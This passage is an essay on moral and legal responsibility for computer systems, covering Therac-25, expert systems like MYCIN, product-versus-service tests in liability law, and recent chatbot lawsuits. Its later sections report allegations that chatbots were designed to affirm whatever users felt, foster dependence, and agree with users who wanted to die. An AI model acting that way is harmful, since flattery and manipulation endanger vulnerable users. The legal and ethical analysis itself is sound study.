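Nissenbaum recommends keeping accountability separate from liability to compensate. Compensation can be divided. If three firms owe a victim $900,000 between them, each might pay $300,000, and the matter is closed once the victim has the money. But when several people are collectively responsible for a harm, Nissenbaum holds each of them fully accountable.

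Nissenbaum rejects the common idea that fifty people who share responsibility have a fiftieth of it each. Her view is convincing if it means that one person's negligence is no smaller because colleagues were negligent too. But they may not all be equally to blame, since one may have been reckless and another slightly careless. A machinist who built a sound turntable for the Therac-25 meets the causal condition for blame but not the fault condition. Nissenbaum supports her view with a murder case in which the court treated three defendants as equals, although it was almost certain which of them had fired. The comparison is weak because conspirators share a purpose, while the people at AECL made separate mistakes.

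Nissenbaum also wanted the computing profession to adopt a standard of care, including simple design, thorough testing, independent audits and good documentation. Investigators could then tell which bugs careful work would have prevented, and engineers under pressure to release a product could point to the standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Deborah Johnson and John Mulvey similarly argued in 1995 that without clear norms for designers, clients and users, it is hard to say who has failed to do their part. Nissenbaum wrote that AECL's developers would count as negligent if Leveson and Turner's guidelines had been known when they built the Therac-25. The guidelines did not appear until 1993, after the machine was built, but some of AECL's failings, such as the lack of documentation, were poor practice by any standard.

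Finally, she proposed strict liability for defective consumer software and for software that greatly affects people's lives. It would compensate victims while investigators worked out who was to blame, and it would give producers a reason to take extraordinary care. She found it strange that the industry called software unusually prone to error but refused to pay for the errors.

Nissenbaum allows that some errors are nobody's fault, but only as the conclusion of a careful investigation. Expert systems probably produce more such cases than radiation machines do. A program can correctly apply rules that good specialists endorse and still recommend the wrong drug, because the evidence about a patient is uncertain. In MYCIN's blinded test, the outside raters often rejected even the prescriptions of Stanford's own specialists. Nissenbaum's strict liability covers defective software, so it would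 not obviously help a patient harmed by advice that was reasonable when the program gave it.

### Duties that come before the harm

The philosopher John Ladd thought the search for blame was part of the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his 1989 essay, he rejected negative responsibility, which concerns blame and punishment after the event, in favour of positive responsibility, which concerns the duties people have because of their roles and relationships. Several people can have such duties at once, even if their connection with a possible harm is indirect and remote.

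Ladd's idea of positive responsibility suits the Therac-25 better than blame does in one important respect. After the first overdose, it was clear that other hospitals should hear about it, even before anyone knew whose fault it was. AECL had a duty to tell them whether or not its machine turned out to be the cause. But AECL neglected that duty for months and faced no immediate consequences, so positive responsibility still needs to be backed by blame and liability.

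K. Cass applied this kind of thinking to expert systems in 1996, again according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Everyone who helps to build or use such a system contributes causally to its advice, so Cass asked what each person should have known and whether that person acted freely:

| Role | Main duties or conditions, according to Cass |
|---|---|
| Manager | Make it easy for staff to report possible problems |
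| Specialist who supplies the knowledge | State the limits of that knowledge, anticipate users' mistakes, and refuse to take part if the problems are too great |
| User who is also a specialist | Evaluate the advice critically |
| User who is a novice | Make full use of the program's help and explanations |

A doctor whose hospital requires staff to follow the program is less responsible for bad advice, because the doctor did not act freely. A doctor is also less responsible if the program does not provide the information needed to judge the advice. The scheme is useful because it assigns duties before anything goes wrong. However, novices such as Mortimer's family, using the home diagnostic program, may read every explanation and still be unable to recognise a bad one.

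### Which decisions to hand over

All these arguments assume that someone has already decided to use the computer. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned that decision in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He accepted that computers might make judicial or psychiatric decisions and sometimes get them right. But he argued that they should not be given such work because they would always decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He believed a computer would remain an outsider to human concerns however much it learned.

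Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting physician, he argued, may know little about a community's way of life and still be its best doctor. Moor thought evidence should determine whether a computer is competent to make a given kind of decision. A long record of results is enough when the standards for success are clear, as in playing checkers or picking winning horses. When the standards are fuzzy, people also need to examine the computer's reasons. Moor gave the example of MYCIN, which could display the rules behind its advice, so a doctor could check a recommendation without knowing the program's overall record.

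Moor was right that Weizenbaum had asserted, without showing, that a computer's reasons must always be unacceptable. But Moor's argument depended on more complete explanations than MYCIN gave. A doctor could follow every step to a recommendation and still not learn that the number attached to *Pseudomonas* combined the likelihood of the organism with the danger of missing it. Weizenbaum's objection was also only partly about accuracy, because if it is wrong for a machine to sentence a person, it is still wrong when the machine makes better decisions.

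Moor went on to reject three general rules, giving a counterexample to each:

- Computers should never make decisions that people want to make. This would forbid a diagnostic program that saved many lives if doctors preferred to do the work themselves.
- Computers should never make decisions that people make better. Some work is so dangerous or tedious that it may be worth accepting slightly worse decisions to spare people from it.
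- Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. If computers drove cars more safely than people did, and most of the remaining accidents followed human interventions, it would be better to prevent the interventions.

He ruled computers out entirely only for decisions about basic goals and values, such as whether to promote human welfare. For all other decisions, people had a continuing duty to ask how the computer's competence had been demonstrated and why it was better to use a computer. He gave the example of a company that says its computer has decided to lay off 20% of the staff, when the computer has only listed the 20% with the least seniority.

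The rule about overriding is the hardest to give up, and Ladd kept a version of it for situations where an error could be disastrous. In *Computers in Control*, the philosopher Arthur Kuflik (1999) argued that people may defer to a reliable machine but must always keep the responsibility to review its performance and withdraw its authority. His view is compatible with Moor's car example, because a government could stop passengers from grabbing the wheel and still take a dangerous model off the road. Kuflik thought that alert staff at Tyler should have been ready to shut down the Therac-25. This could have spared the first patient the second burst of radiation, but not the first, which lasted less than a second. Review between patients offered much more protection than supervision during treatment, and it depended on hospitals learning about one another's accidents.

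### Designs that weaken the sense of responsibility

Even a person with full authority over a program may stop feeling responsible for its results. *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (Friedman and Kahn, 1992) described two ways design can cause this. A system can leave its users with only mechanical tasks whose purpose they barely understand, so they no longer see the outcome as their doing. Or it can imitate a person, so users treat it as someone who shares the responsibility.

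Friedman and Kahn cite an experiment in which nuclear power plant operators handled a simulated failure with help from an expert system. Although the operators had been told about the system's limits, they expected it to "know" that the cooling systems had failed without anyone entering that information, presumably because a human expert would have found out. Friedman and Kahn therefore favoured interfaces that do not imitate conversation and make it obvious that the user is acting, such as those where the user drags a file to a picture of a bin.

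Friedman and Kahn's main medical example was APACHE, a computer model intended to help decide when to withdraw life support. Its developers said that it should only advise, but Friedman and Kahn thought this might not last. If APACHE did well for long enough, doctors would come to trust it, and its advice would acquire the authority of the medical community. A doctor who disagreed would then seem to be challenging the whole profession, so APACHE would in practice be making the decision, even if its official role was still to advise. This was a prediction, since hospitals were not yet using APACHE to treat patients. There is also the opposite risk that a doctor will reject good advice in order to feel responsible, which does not help the patient.

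### Could the program itself be responsible?

Friedman and Kahn argued that a computer could not be morally responsible. In their example, a boulder kills a hiker. If the ground shifted, nobody is responsible, but if someone pushed the boulder in order to kill, that person is, because they acted with intention. Their argument has three premises: moral responsibility requires intentional states such as beliefs and desires, human intentions cause human actions, and computers as people then conceived of them could not have intentions. For the last premise they relied on the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by matching symbols according to a rule book, without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer also processes symbols without understanding them.

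The last premise is the contested one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett and William Bechtel thought computers could in principle have the intentions responsibility requires, although Bechtel added that people would still be responsible for preparing them. John Snapper reached Friedman and Kahn's conclusion in 1985 without denying that computers choose. He argued that a computer can deliberate but cannot regret what it has done, so it cannot act voluntarily in the sense moral responsibility requires.

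In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the legal scholar Lawrence Solum considered whether an AI could be a legal person, which is anything the law allows to have rights and duties, as companies already do. He imagined an AI gradually taking over the work of a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. At first the AI only helps a human trustee. Later, people who set up trusts prefer the AI's decisions and tell the human to follow them. Eventually the human has nothing left to do, and people setting up trusts want to appoint the AI alone.

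One objection to making an AI a trustee is that trustees need judgement when circumstances change unexpectedly. Solum considered having a human take over in those cases. Another is that a trustee has to make good any losses it wrongly causes, and an AI has no money of its own. Solum answered that it could be insured. Insurance would provide compensation, but in Nissenbaum's terms it provides liability without accountability, because the insurer pays and nobody explains what went wrong. She thought it a mistake to wait for philosophers to settle whether computers really decide or intend before identifying the people who will answer for what computers do.

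### The barriers after machine learning

Nissenbaum and three colleagues returned to her argument about 25 years later in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper et al., 2022). They examined how the barriers change when developers train a system on data instead of writing its rules.

The problem of many hands grows with machine learning because more people contribute to each system. One group defines the task and collects the data, others choose and train the model, and others monitor it in use. Many developers start with a general-purpose model that a large company has already trained, which is itself the work of many people. With MYCIN, an investigator could at least find the rule behind a recommendation and ask who had written it, but a trained model usually has no such rule.

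Bugs become harder to distinguish from normal operation. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a model that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. In 10,000 cases it would make about 600 mistakes, and its developers could describe them all as expected. If it made more, they could blame a bug for the extra ones. Either way, nobody would have to answer for a missed cancer, although people chose the training data and the measure of accuracy, and decided when the model was good enough to release.

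Developers can also blame chance. Training usually involves some randomness, and in one study Cooper and colleagues cite, changing only the order of the training examples noticeably changed how well a model detected tumours. Developers can also blame the user, which Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. An article on AIhub adds that such people also do much of the corrective work that prevents failures, but the AI gets the credit. Companies that own these systems now use trade secrecy to keep independent auditors away from them.

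A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a more pessimistic argument, made by Andreas Matthias in 2004, that a "responsibility gap" is growing because it is unreasonable to hold people responsible for machines they can no longer control. Cooper and colleagues think that tracing a harm through the stages of development is difficult but possible, and they recommend audits at every stage. Their disagreement with Matthias depends on what fault requires. The gap is real if fault requires predicting the particular mistake, but much of it closes if it is enough to have released a system without the care that its known error rate called for. For harms that remain after everyone has taken care, Cooper and colleagues again recommend strict liability.

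Nissenbaum had asked who should step forward to answer. Cooper and colleagues also draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain itself to another, called the forum, which can question it, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. In their combined view, a system of accountability has to settle who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

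The Therac-25 case shows why it matters who demands answers. Hospitals' questions and the Canadian regulator's requests changed little at AECL, the machine's manufacturer, which began to give fuller answers only after the FDA had declared the machine defective.

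## Whether a program counts as a product

In the 1960s, American courts made it much easier for people hurt by defective goods to sue. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces the change to Roger Traynor, a justice of the California Supreme Court. Under mass production, people bought goods from shops rather than from the makers, so they usually had no contract with the manufacturer to sue on. To prove negligence, they had to find the careless step in a long production process. Traynor argued that manufacturers should pay for injuries from their defective goods because they could foresee hazards that the public could not, and could insure against them as a cost of doing business.

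The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law judges often follow, stated the rule in general form in 1965. According to Mortimer, the rule makes a seller strictly liable for an injury if the product was defective when sold, was unreasonably dangerous and reached the user without substantial change. The rule generally does not cover purely financial losses, and it applies only to products. Someone injured by a service, such as a surgeon's operation, has to prove negligence.

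Liability therefore seemed to depend heavily on whether a program counted as a product. The Therac-25 would have been an easy case, because its software came inside a machine that was plainly a product. An expert system on a disk was harder to classify, because it contained little except advice, and professional advice is usually a service.

### Four tests and a suit of clothes

Mortimer collected four tests, drawing mostly on a 1981 article by Brannigan and Dayhoff. The table gives the approximate result of each test for a system written for one hospital and for a diagnosis program sold to families.

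| Test | What suggests a product | Custom hospital system | Home diagnosis program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangibility | A physical thing with value of its own | Doubtful, since the patient never sees it | Stronger, since the buyer uses it directly |
| Ownership | The injured person possesses it | No, the hospital or doctor does | Yes |
| Correctability | Someone can repair it after delivery | Yes | Yes |
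| Method of distribution | Many buyers get the same thing | No, there is one customer | Yes |

Correctability does not distinguish the two systems, because programmers can debug either. One of Mortimer's own examples counts against using ownership instead. In *Magrine v. Krasnica*, a New Jersey case, a hypodermic needle broke in a dental patient's jaw. The patient did not own the needle, yet the court thought that its manufacturer should be liable, not the dentist. It is hard to see why a program that a hospital owns should be treated differently.

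All software is hard to classify as tangible or intangible. The buyer pays for the rules on the disk, which are useless until a computer runs them. One writer whom Mortimer quotes tried to avoid this problem by comparing a computer's output to manufactured goods, since a machine produces the output through identifiable steps.

Whether a program counts as a product therefore depends mostly on how it is distributed. Mortimer borrowed a comparison from a 1980 comment in the *Oklahoma Law Review*, which likened buying software to buying a suit. She classed writing a system for one hospital as a service, like tailoring a suit to a customer's measurements. She classed identical copies of a program sold to anyone as products, like ready-made suits. Buying a ready-made suit and having it altered combines a product with a service, and a court must then decide which rules apply.

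The comparison is least helpful for the altered suit, and much professional software started as a standard package that someone then adapted. Mortimer used this category mainly for cases where a doctor adds professional judgement to a finished program, but that judgement does not change the program as a tailor changes a suit. She also listed MYCIN and INTERNIST as ready-made systems, although neither had ever been on sale.

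A better example was COMET, an expert system that the British Medical Association published to advise doctors on patients' consent to treatment. It had more than a hundred rules, came on a disk by mail order and displayed a notice that the user was responsible for all decisions. Mortimer thought it was arguably a product but doubted that strict liability would extend to its advice, because a doctor had to decide whether to follow it. But if doctors came to rely on COMET as a standard tool, its maker's position might become more like that of a company that sells scalpels.

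By contrast, she considered the national computer network that matched donated organs with patients a service, because its data changed constantly and hospitals paid fees to use it instead of owning a copy. Her reasoning matters more now than it did in 1989, because most people use AI systems that run on the developer's computers.

Judges had more experience with a related question, whether software was a "good" under American sales law. Levy and Bell (1990), in *Software Product Liability*, describe several ways of deciding this. One court held that a petroleum company's contract for custom software was for services, because $55,968 of the $59,828 price was for labour and support. Another court considered the seller's training, repairs and upgrades incidental and called the software a good. When a hospital sued a developer, the developer pointed out that the hospital had wanted a tax credit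 available only for tangible property, and the jury found that the contract was for goods. These rulings determined which contract rules applied, not who was liable for an injury. But Levy and Bell warned software companies that a court that called a program a good for one purpose was more likely to do so for the other.

### Who should bear the loss

Since the tests often conflicted, much of the argument was about policy. Supporters of strict liability stressed that a mass producer can spread losses. If a home diagnosis program sells 50,000 copies and injures one user, causing $500,000 in damages, the producer can cover the damages by adding $10 to the price of each copy, while the user would have to bear them alone. The developer of a custom system has only one customer to charge, which is one reason Mortimer preferred negligence for custom systems.

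Supporters also argued that the producer knew the program best and would test it more thoroughly if every defect cost money.

Opponents of strict liability feared that its cost would keep useful programs off the market. Insurance was not always available, and large companies could cover their own losses more easily than small ones, so strict liability might drive small companies out. Mortimer added that programs offering cheap diagnosis at home would weaken doctors' monopoly on medical decisions, and that liability could protect the monopoly by discouraging these programs.

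Nobody knew how often programs injured people, so nobody could say how serious this danger was. If buyers would not pay enough to cover the harm a program did, that would normally be a good reason not to sell it. Diagnostic programs may be an exception, because they can prevent a great deal of illness without earning their producers anything extra, while the producers would still pay for every injury.

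Another objection was that medicine is uncertain. Mortimer asked why a company whose program practises medicine should meet a higher standard than a doctor does. Levy and Bell made a similar point about the Therac-25. They supposed that such a program would contain clinical rules of thumb, so its developer, like a doctor, could not guarantee good results. The objection applies better to MYCIN than to a control program like the Therac-25's, but it is too strong even for MYCIN, since a failed treatment does not prove that the program was defective.

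### Charts, a cookbook and mushrooms

Because there were almost no rulings on software, lawyers looked for cases in which wrong information had injured someone. The most promising involved Jeppesen, which published aeronautical charts. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a chart wrongly showed that an airport had a full instrument landing system, and a plane crashed, killing everyone on board. The court held that the chart was a product because Jeppesen mass-produced its charts and buyers relied on them without altering them. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), another court held Jeppesen strictly liable for a faulty landing procedure even though it had taken the information from the government.

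However, a Florida court held in *Cardozo v. True* (1977), which Levy and Bell cite, that the information in a cookbook was not a product. The bookseller was therefore not strictly liable for failing to warn a woman who was poisoned by an exotic ingredient in one of its recipes.

The best-known case of this kind is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, became critically ill, and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court that had decided *Brocklesby* ruled for the publisher, reasoning that product liability law was about tangible things and that liability without fault for ideas could discourage people from sharing them. The court did not overturn the chart cases. It compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use directly, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to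 use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce its intended result might be another such tool.

*Software Defect Classes and No-fault Liability* (Turner and Richardson, 1999) cites *Winter* as stating that software is a product. That goes too far, because the court said only that software might be a product, and the case did not involve software.

The comparison is still useful for expert systems. If someone printed MYCIN's 450 rules as a book, a doctor would have to find the relevant ones and apply them to the patient. The program did that work itself, which makes it more like the compass, but its contents were more like the mushroom guide's. A surveyor can check whether an airport has a landing system, but the extra weight MYCIN gave to *Pseudomonas* was a judgement, and good specialists might disagree with it.

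The American Law Institute returned to the question in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998. Section 19 defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count as products if people distribute and use them enough like tangible property for the same rules to be appropriate, but services do not. The definition does not mention software, so a court has to decide whether a given program is enough like tangible property. In 1999 Turner and Richardson wrote that strict product liability had "yet to be applied to software products", although most commentators thought it should cover at least the software inside mass-produced machines.

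### A bug in every copy

Even if a court treated a program as a product, the plaintiff might gain less than expected. Under the 1998 Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the seller is liable for that defect regardless of how careful the seller was. A design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This test is close to negligence, so the older rule of liability regardless of care survives mainly for manufacturing defects.

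With cars, it is usually clear whether a defect comes from manufacturing, such as a cracked axle in one car, or from design, such as a fuel tank placed dangerously in every car of a model. Turner and Richardson concluded that software faults cannot be classified as reliably. Courts normally compare the faulty item with others of its kind or with the manufacturer's specifications. But copies of a program are identical, so they all share the fault, and specifications are rarely complete. A court would have had trouble deciding whether the Tyler bug in the Therac-25 departed from the intended design, because AECL had written down so little of that design.

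Some writers thought that only a damaged disk or a copying error could be a manufacturing defect in software. Mortimer also included programmers' mistakes in carrying out the designer's instructions. In the case of her home program, she would hold the producer strictly liable if the designers specified a question about asthma and a programmer accidentally left it out. If none of the designers thought of asthma, the family would have to prove negligence. The program would behave identically in both cases, so the family would need the developer's records to tell which claim it had.

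A 1974 Oregon decision offered a compromise. The court assumed that the manufacturer had known about the danger in its design, so the injured person did not have to prove that the danger was foreseeable. The remaining issue was whether it was reasonable to sell the product despite the danger.

### Social media and chatbots

For decades after the first articles on expert systems, American courts generally treated software as a service. The question came up again in lawsuits over social media. In October 2023, a California judge overseeing many of them held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims to continue. According to SCOCAblog, she reasoned that nobody can touch a platform and that everyone uses it differently, and she thought negligence was more adaptable to a new technology. In March 2026, a jury in one of these cases found Meta and YouTube negligent, so the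 plaintiff won even though the platforms had not been classified as products.

Other judges have divided the question into smaller ones. A federal court in California asked whether particular functions of a platform, rather than the platform as a whole, were similar enough to tangible property to count as products. In *Neville v. Snap*, which concerned young people who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat, a state judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims go ahead.

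SCOCAblog argues that an app is like a hammer, which is a product whatever its owner does with it. This comparison omits the difficulty with expert systems and chatbots, which is that the harm comes from the information or advice they provide.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to its chatbots and killed himself. The company argued that the app was a service. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claim of defective design. As quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, she held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". At this early stage she was ruling on whether the claim could proceed, and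 she did not decide whether the app was defective.

Her distinction resembles the one in *Winter*, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is fairly clearly part of the app, and a character's remark about suicide looks like an expression within it. But if the developer trained the model to agree with its users, and it agrees with someone who wants to die, the design choice shows only in the chatbot's words. Those words also have no human author whose freedom to share ideas needs protecting, at least not in the way the mushroom guide's did. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

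The largest test so far is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), twelve lawsuits against OpenAI that the Superior Court of California in San Francisco coordinated on 3 February. The lawyers who asked for coordination alleged that the company had designed ChatGPT to encourage psychological dependence, through features such as a lasting memory of intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy and a tendency to affirm whatever users felt. The judge decided only that the cases were complex and belonged together. OpenAI supported coordination, and two of the plaintiffs opposed it. The order's title is therefore weak evidence that courts are embracing such arguments, although *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) cites it as a sign that they are.

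By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that whether ChatGPT is a product or a service remains a central question. OpenAI calls it a service. Mortimer's four tests would not settle the question, because ChatGPT is intangible and its users do not own it, but OpenAI can correct it and distributes it to the public on a very large scale. Mortimer's view of the organ network would favour OpenAI, but her example of the ready-made suit would favour the families.

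A federal judge may also have to decide whether a program counts as a product. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. That case includes strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn.

Some plaintiffs have a stronger case if a program counts as a professional service instead of a product. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes one such plaintiff, an insurance company that accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence because someone used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit. Mortimer's home diagnosis program also now has a real counterpart. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay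 care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs.

Even if judges accept that chatbots are products, the plaintiffs must still show a defect. California has two tests for a defective design. A plaintiff can argue, as the parents do in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the coordinated cases, that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or the court can weigh the design's benefits against its risks, including whether a safer design was feasible. With Mortimer's program, a lawyer could propose adding a question about asthma. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that a language model's answer does not correspond to a particular instruction that someone wrote. Plaintiffs are therefore more likely to propose safeguards around the model, such as a feature that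 flags conversations about suicide.

### Europe's two directives

A 1985 European directive required member states to write strict product liability into their own laws. It defined products as "all movables" and added electricity, but it did not mention software, and lawyers disagreed about whether a program was a movable. The European Commission said in 1988 that the directive covered software, but its opinion did not bind the courts.

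In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case much like the one about the cookbook. An Austrian newspaper's health column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 law and defines software as a product, whether it comes on a disk or runs on the supplier's computers. Its preamble includes AI systems. Both of Mortimer's programs would be products under this definition, because it has no exception for custom work. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also counts medically recognised psychological harm as an injury and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes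 proof excessively difficult.

The preamble still excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. The law would therefore still not cover the horseradish advice if a newspaper printed it, but a chatbot that gave the same advice would be a product. A claimant must show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts will have to decide when a wrong answer makes it defective.

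Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after 8 December. The 1985 directive still governs older products and allows claims for up to ten years after a product first goes into circulation, so courts could still be deciding in the 2030s whether some programs are movables.

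## How a negligence claim over an expert system's advice would run

If a court treats a program as a service, or finds the fault in its design, the injured person usually has to prove negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. An invented case shows how each of these applies when the harm comes from advice.

A hospital buys an expert system that recommends antibiotics. The vendor's knowledge engineer wrote its rules after interviewing a specialist in infectious disease. The rules cover the site of the infection, the likely organisms and the patient's kidney function, but not allergies. A physician enters the details of a woman with pneumonia, and the program recommends penicillin. Her chart records a severe reaction to penicillin ten years earlier. The physician prescribes the drug without reading the chart, and the patient goes into shock and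 suffers permanent brain damage.

### Who owed her a duty

The plaintiff's lawyer would probably sue everyone involved. In *Expert System Liability*, a message to the electronic digest AIList, Cole (1987) predicted that plaintiffs would do this because the law did not make clear who was liable.

| Defendant | Duty to the patient | Likely evidence of carelessness | Main reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Clear, from treating her | Did not read the chart | The program seemed reliable |
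| Hospital | Clear, from admitting her | Never checked what the program left out | The physician should have noticed |
| Vendor | Probable, since the advice was about patients like her | Sold the program without an allergy question | The physician made the decision |
| Knowledge engineer | Less certain | Never asked when a drug would be unsafe | The specialist did not mention allergies |
| Specialist | Least certain | Did not state the limits of the rules | Every doctor checks for allergies anyway |

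Malpractice law depends on the professional relationship that a physician and a patient agree to. Mortimer pointed out that the patient has no such relationship with a programmer, so a claim against the vendor would have to rest on ordinary negligence.

For an investor who had followed a program's advice, Cole pointed to Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which covers financial loss from information that a business carelessly supplies for the guidance of others. Section 311 fits an injured patient better because it covers physical harm from careless misinformation, including harm to third persons whom the supplier should expect the information to endanger. A vendor of antibiotic advice could hardly claim that it had not expected errors to put patients at risk.

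The specialist might be at greater risk of liability than the table suggests. Cole thought a company probably could not fully shield its licensed professionals. Other staff might have to ask the company to cover their losses, and whether they succeeded would depend partly on their employment contracts.

### Who was careless

The case against the physician is simple, because a reasonable physician checks for allergies before giving penicillin. Mortimer, following Brannigan and Dayhoff, compared medical programs to navigational charts. A doctor may rely on a program to flag the test results it was built to flag, but must also consider what they know about a patient's unusual susceptibilities.

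The hospital's liability would depend largely on how it chose the program. Mortimer thought a jury might find a physician negligent for buying a new system without first checking what other doctors thought of it. The same reasoning would apply to a hospital, especially if it had told its staff to follow the program.

The vendor's position is harder to judge. Frank (1988), in *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part Two*, thought a court should not infer a defect from an incorrect diagnosis alone, because the law requires only that human physicians' diagnoses be reasonable. He expected courts to have great difficulty separating programming errors from legitimate mistakes of judgement. Specialists disagreed with one another in MYCIN's blinded test, which supports his view.

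The missing allergy question is not a close call of that kind. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for such decisions: a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose that adding the question would cost the vendor $5,000, that hospitals will use the program 20,000 times, and that the omission injures one patient in 10,000, with average damages of $500,000. The expected loss is

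20,000 × 1/10,000 × $500,000 = $1,000,000

or 200 times the cost of the precaution. The formula is much less helpful for a rule like MYCIN's extra weight for *Pseudomonas*. Lowering that weight might spare some patients an unnecessary drug and leave others with an untreated infection, so it is unclear which version is the precaution.

Proof is also easier here than in most software cases, because anyone who runs the antibiotic program can see that it has no question about allergies. The mathematician and lawyer Michael Gemignani, whose 1981 article Mortimer drew on, thought a plaintiff in a software case might need an expert witness to find the defect and explain exactly what the maker should have done. Mortimer doubted that the plaintiff could use *res ipsa loquitur*, the doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself, because programs contain errors even when their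 makers are careful.

The patient's lawyer would still have to say what a careful vendor does, with no professional standard to cite. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court refused to create a new tort of "computer malpractice". According to the Texas Lawbook, American courts since 1989 have almost universally declined to hold software engineers to the standards of doctors or lawyers.

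Frank expected the required level of care to depend on the program's design. A "deep" system reasons from a causal model of its subject, such as how a drug acts on the body, and should give acceptable results wherever the model holds. A "shallow" one, like the antibiotic program, has only rules of thumb, so he thought courts would expect more vigilance from its developer. He also thought reasonable care included stating the system's limitations. A clear notice that the program ignores allergies would help the vendor considerably. But a physician would not learn what to check from a notice like COMET's, which said that the physician is responsible for all decisions.

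The claims against the knowledge engineer and the specialist depend on what they said in their interviews. Specialists often leave out what seems obvious to them. Cole asked who is responsible when a mistake falls between the two jobs, as when nobody realised that an investment program needed rules about the mood of the market. He also asked whether the specialists knew the computer would do more than crunch numbers. If this specialist thought the rules were for a teaching program, leaving out allergies would look much less careless.

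### Whether the physician's judgement breaks the chain

The missing question and the unread chart both caused the injury, in the sense that correcting either would probably have prevented it. But liability also requires a cause to be close enough to the harm. Frank argued that the physician's judgement would usually be a "superseding event", which breaks the chain of causation between the program and the injury, unless the program communicated directly with the patient.

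Frank supported this with an argument from medical licensing. Only doctors may practise medicine, so a physician who blames an expert system for improper treatment admits to letting the computer act as a doctor. He held that doctors must accept complete responsibility for professional mistakes in return for their monopoly.

This is a strong argument against the physician, but it protects the vendor less than Frank supposed. The physician's admission does not show that the vendor was careful, since both can be negligent. American courts also generally hold that a later careless act does not break the chain of causation if the defendant should have expected it, and a company that sells advice to busy physicians should expect some of them to follow it without checking. Also, not every kind of reliance amounts to an admission of negligence. Mortimer noted that medical staff routinely relied on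 the programs in CT scanners without questioning their accuracy.

Frank's defence works best when the physician had the time, information and knowledge to disagree, as may be the case when the chart records an allergy. The omission easiest to prove against the vendor is also the one the physician could most easily have caught. If the program had recommended a subtly unsuitable drug, few physicians would have noticed, so the chain of causation would be harder to break. But the vendor could argue that the recommendation was a reasonable judgement. A claim against the vendor is strongest when any specialist would recognise the mistake but an ordinary physician would not.

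### Who ends up paying

The patient can claim her medical costs, lost earnings and suffering. If the physician pays, the physician may try to recover the money from the vendor. Frank pointed out that the physician has lost only money, which strict liability generally does not cover, so the physician would have to prove negligence. That would be difficult if the vendor had tested its program carefully and warned of its limits.

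A defendant's wealth could also affect who was sued. RISKS Forum's *RISKS-FORUM Digest* (1987) carried an example from a reader, Dean Sutherland, in which a court awards $10 million against two defendants. One is 99% at fault but has only $10,000, and the other is 1% at fault and has $1 billion. Under the traditional rule, the plaintiff could collect the remaining $9,990,000 from the second defendant. California had recently limited that rule, but only for losses such as pain and suffering, not for medical bills or lost wages. Where the old rule survived, a lawyer had good reason to sue a rich vendor with a small share of the blame.

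### The risk of not using the program

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Learned Hand's decisions, suggests that refusing to use such a program may not protect a physician from liability. In 1928 two tugs towing coal barges along the American east coast met a gale, and each lost a barge. Neither had a working radio receiver. With one, the masters would have heard the forecasts and taken shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand held this owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, and courts ultimately decide what care requires.

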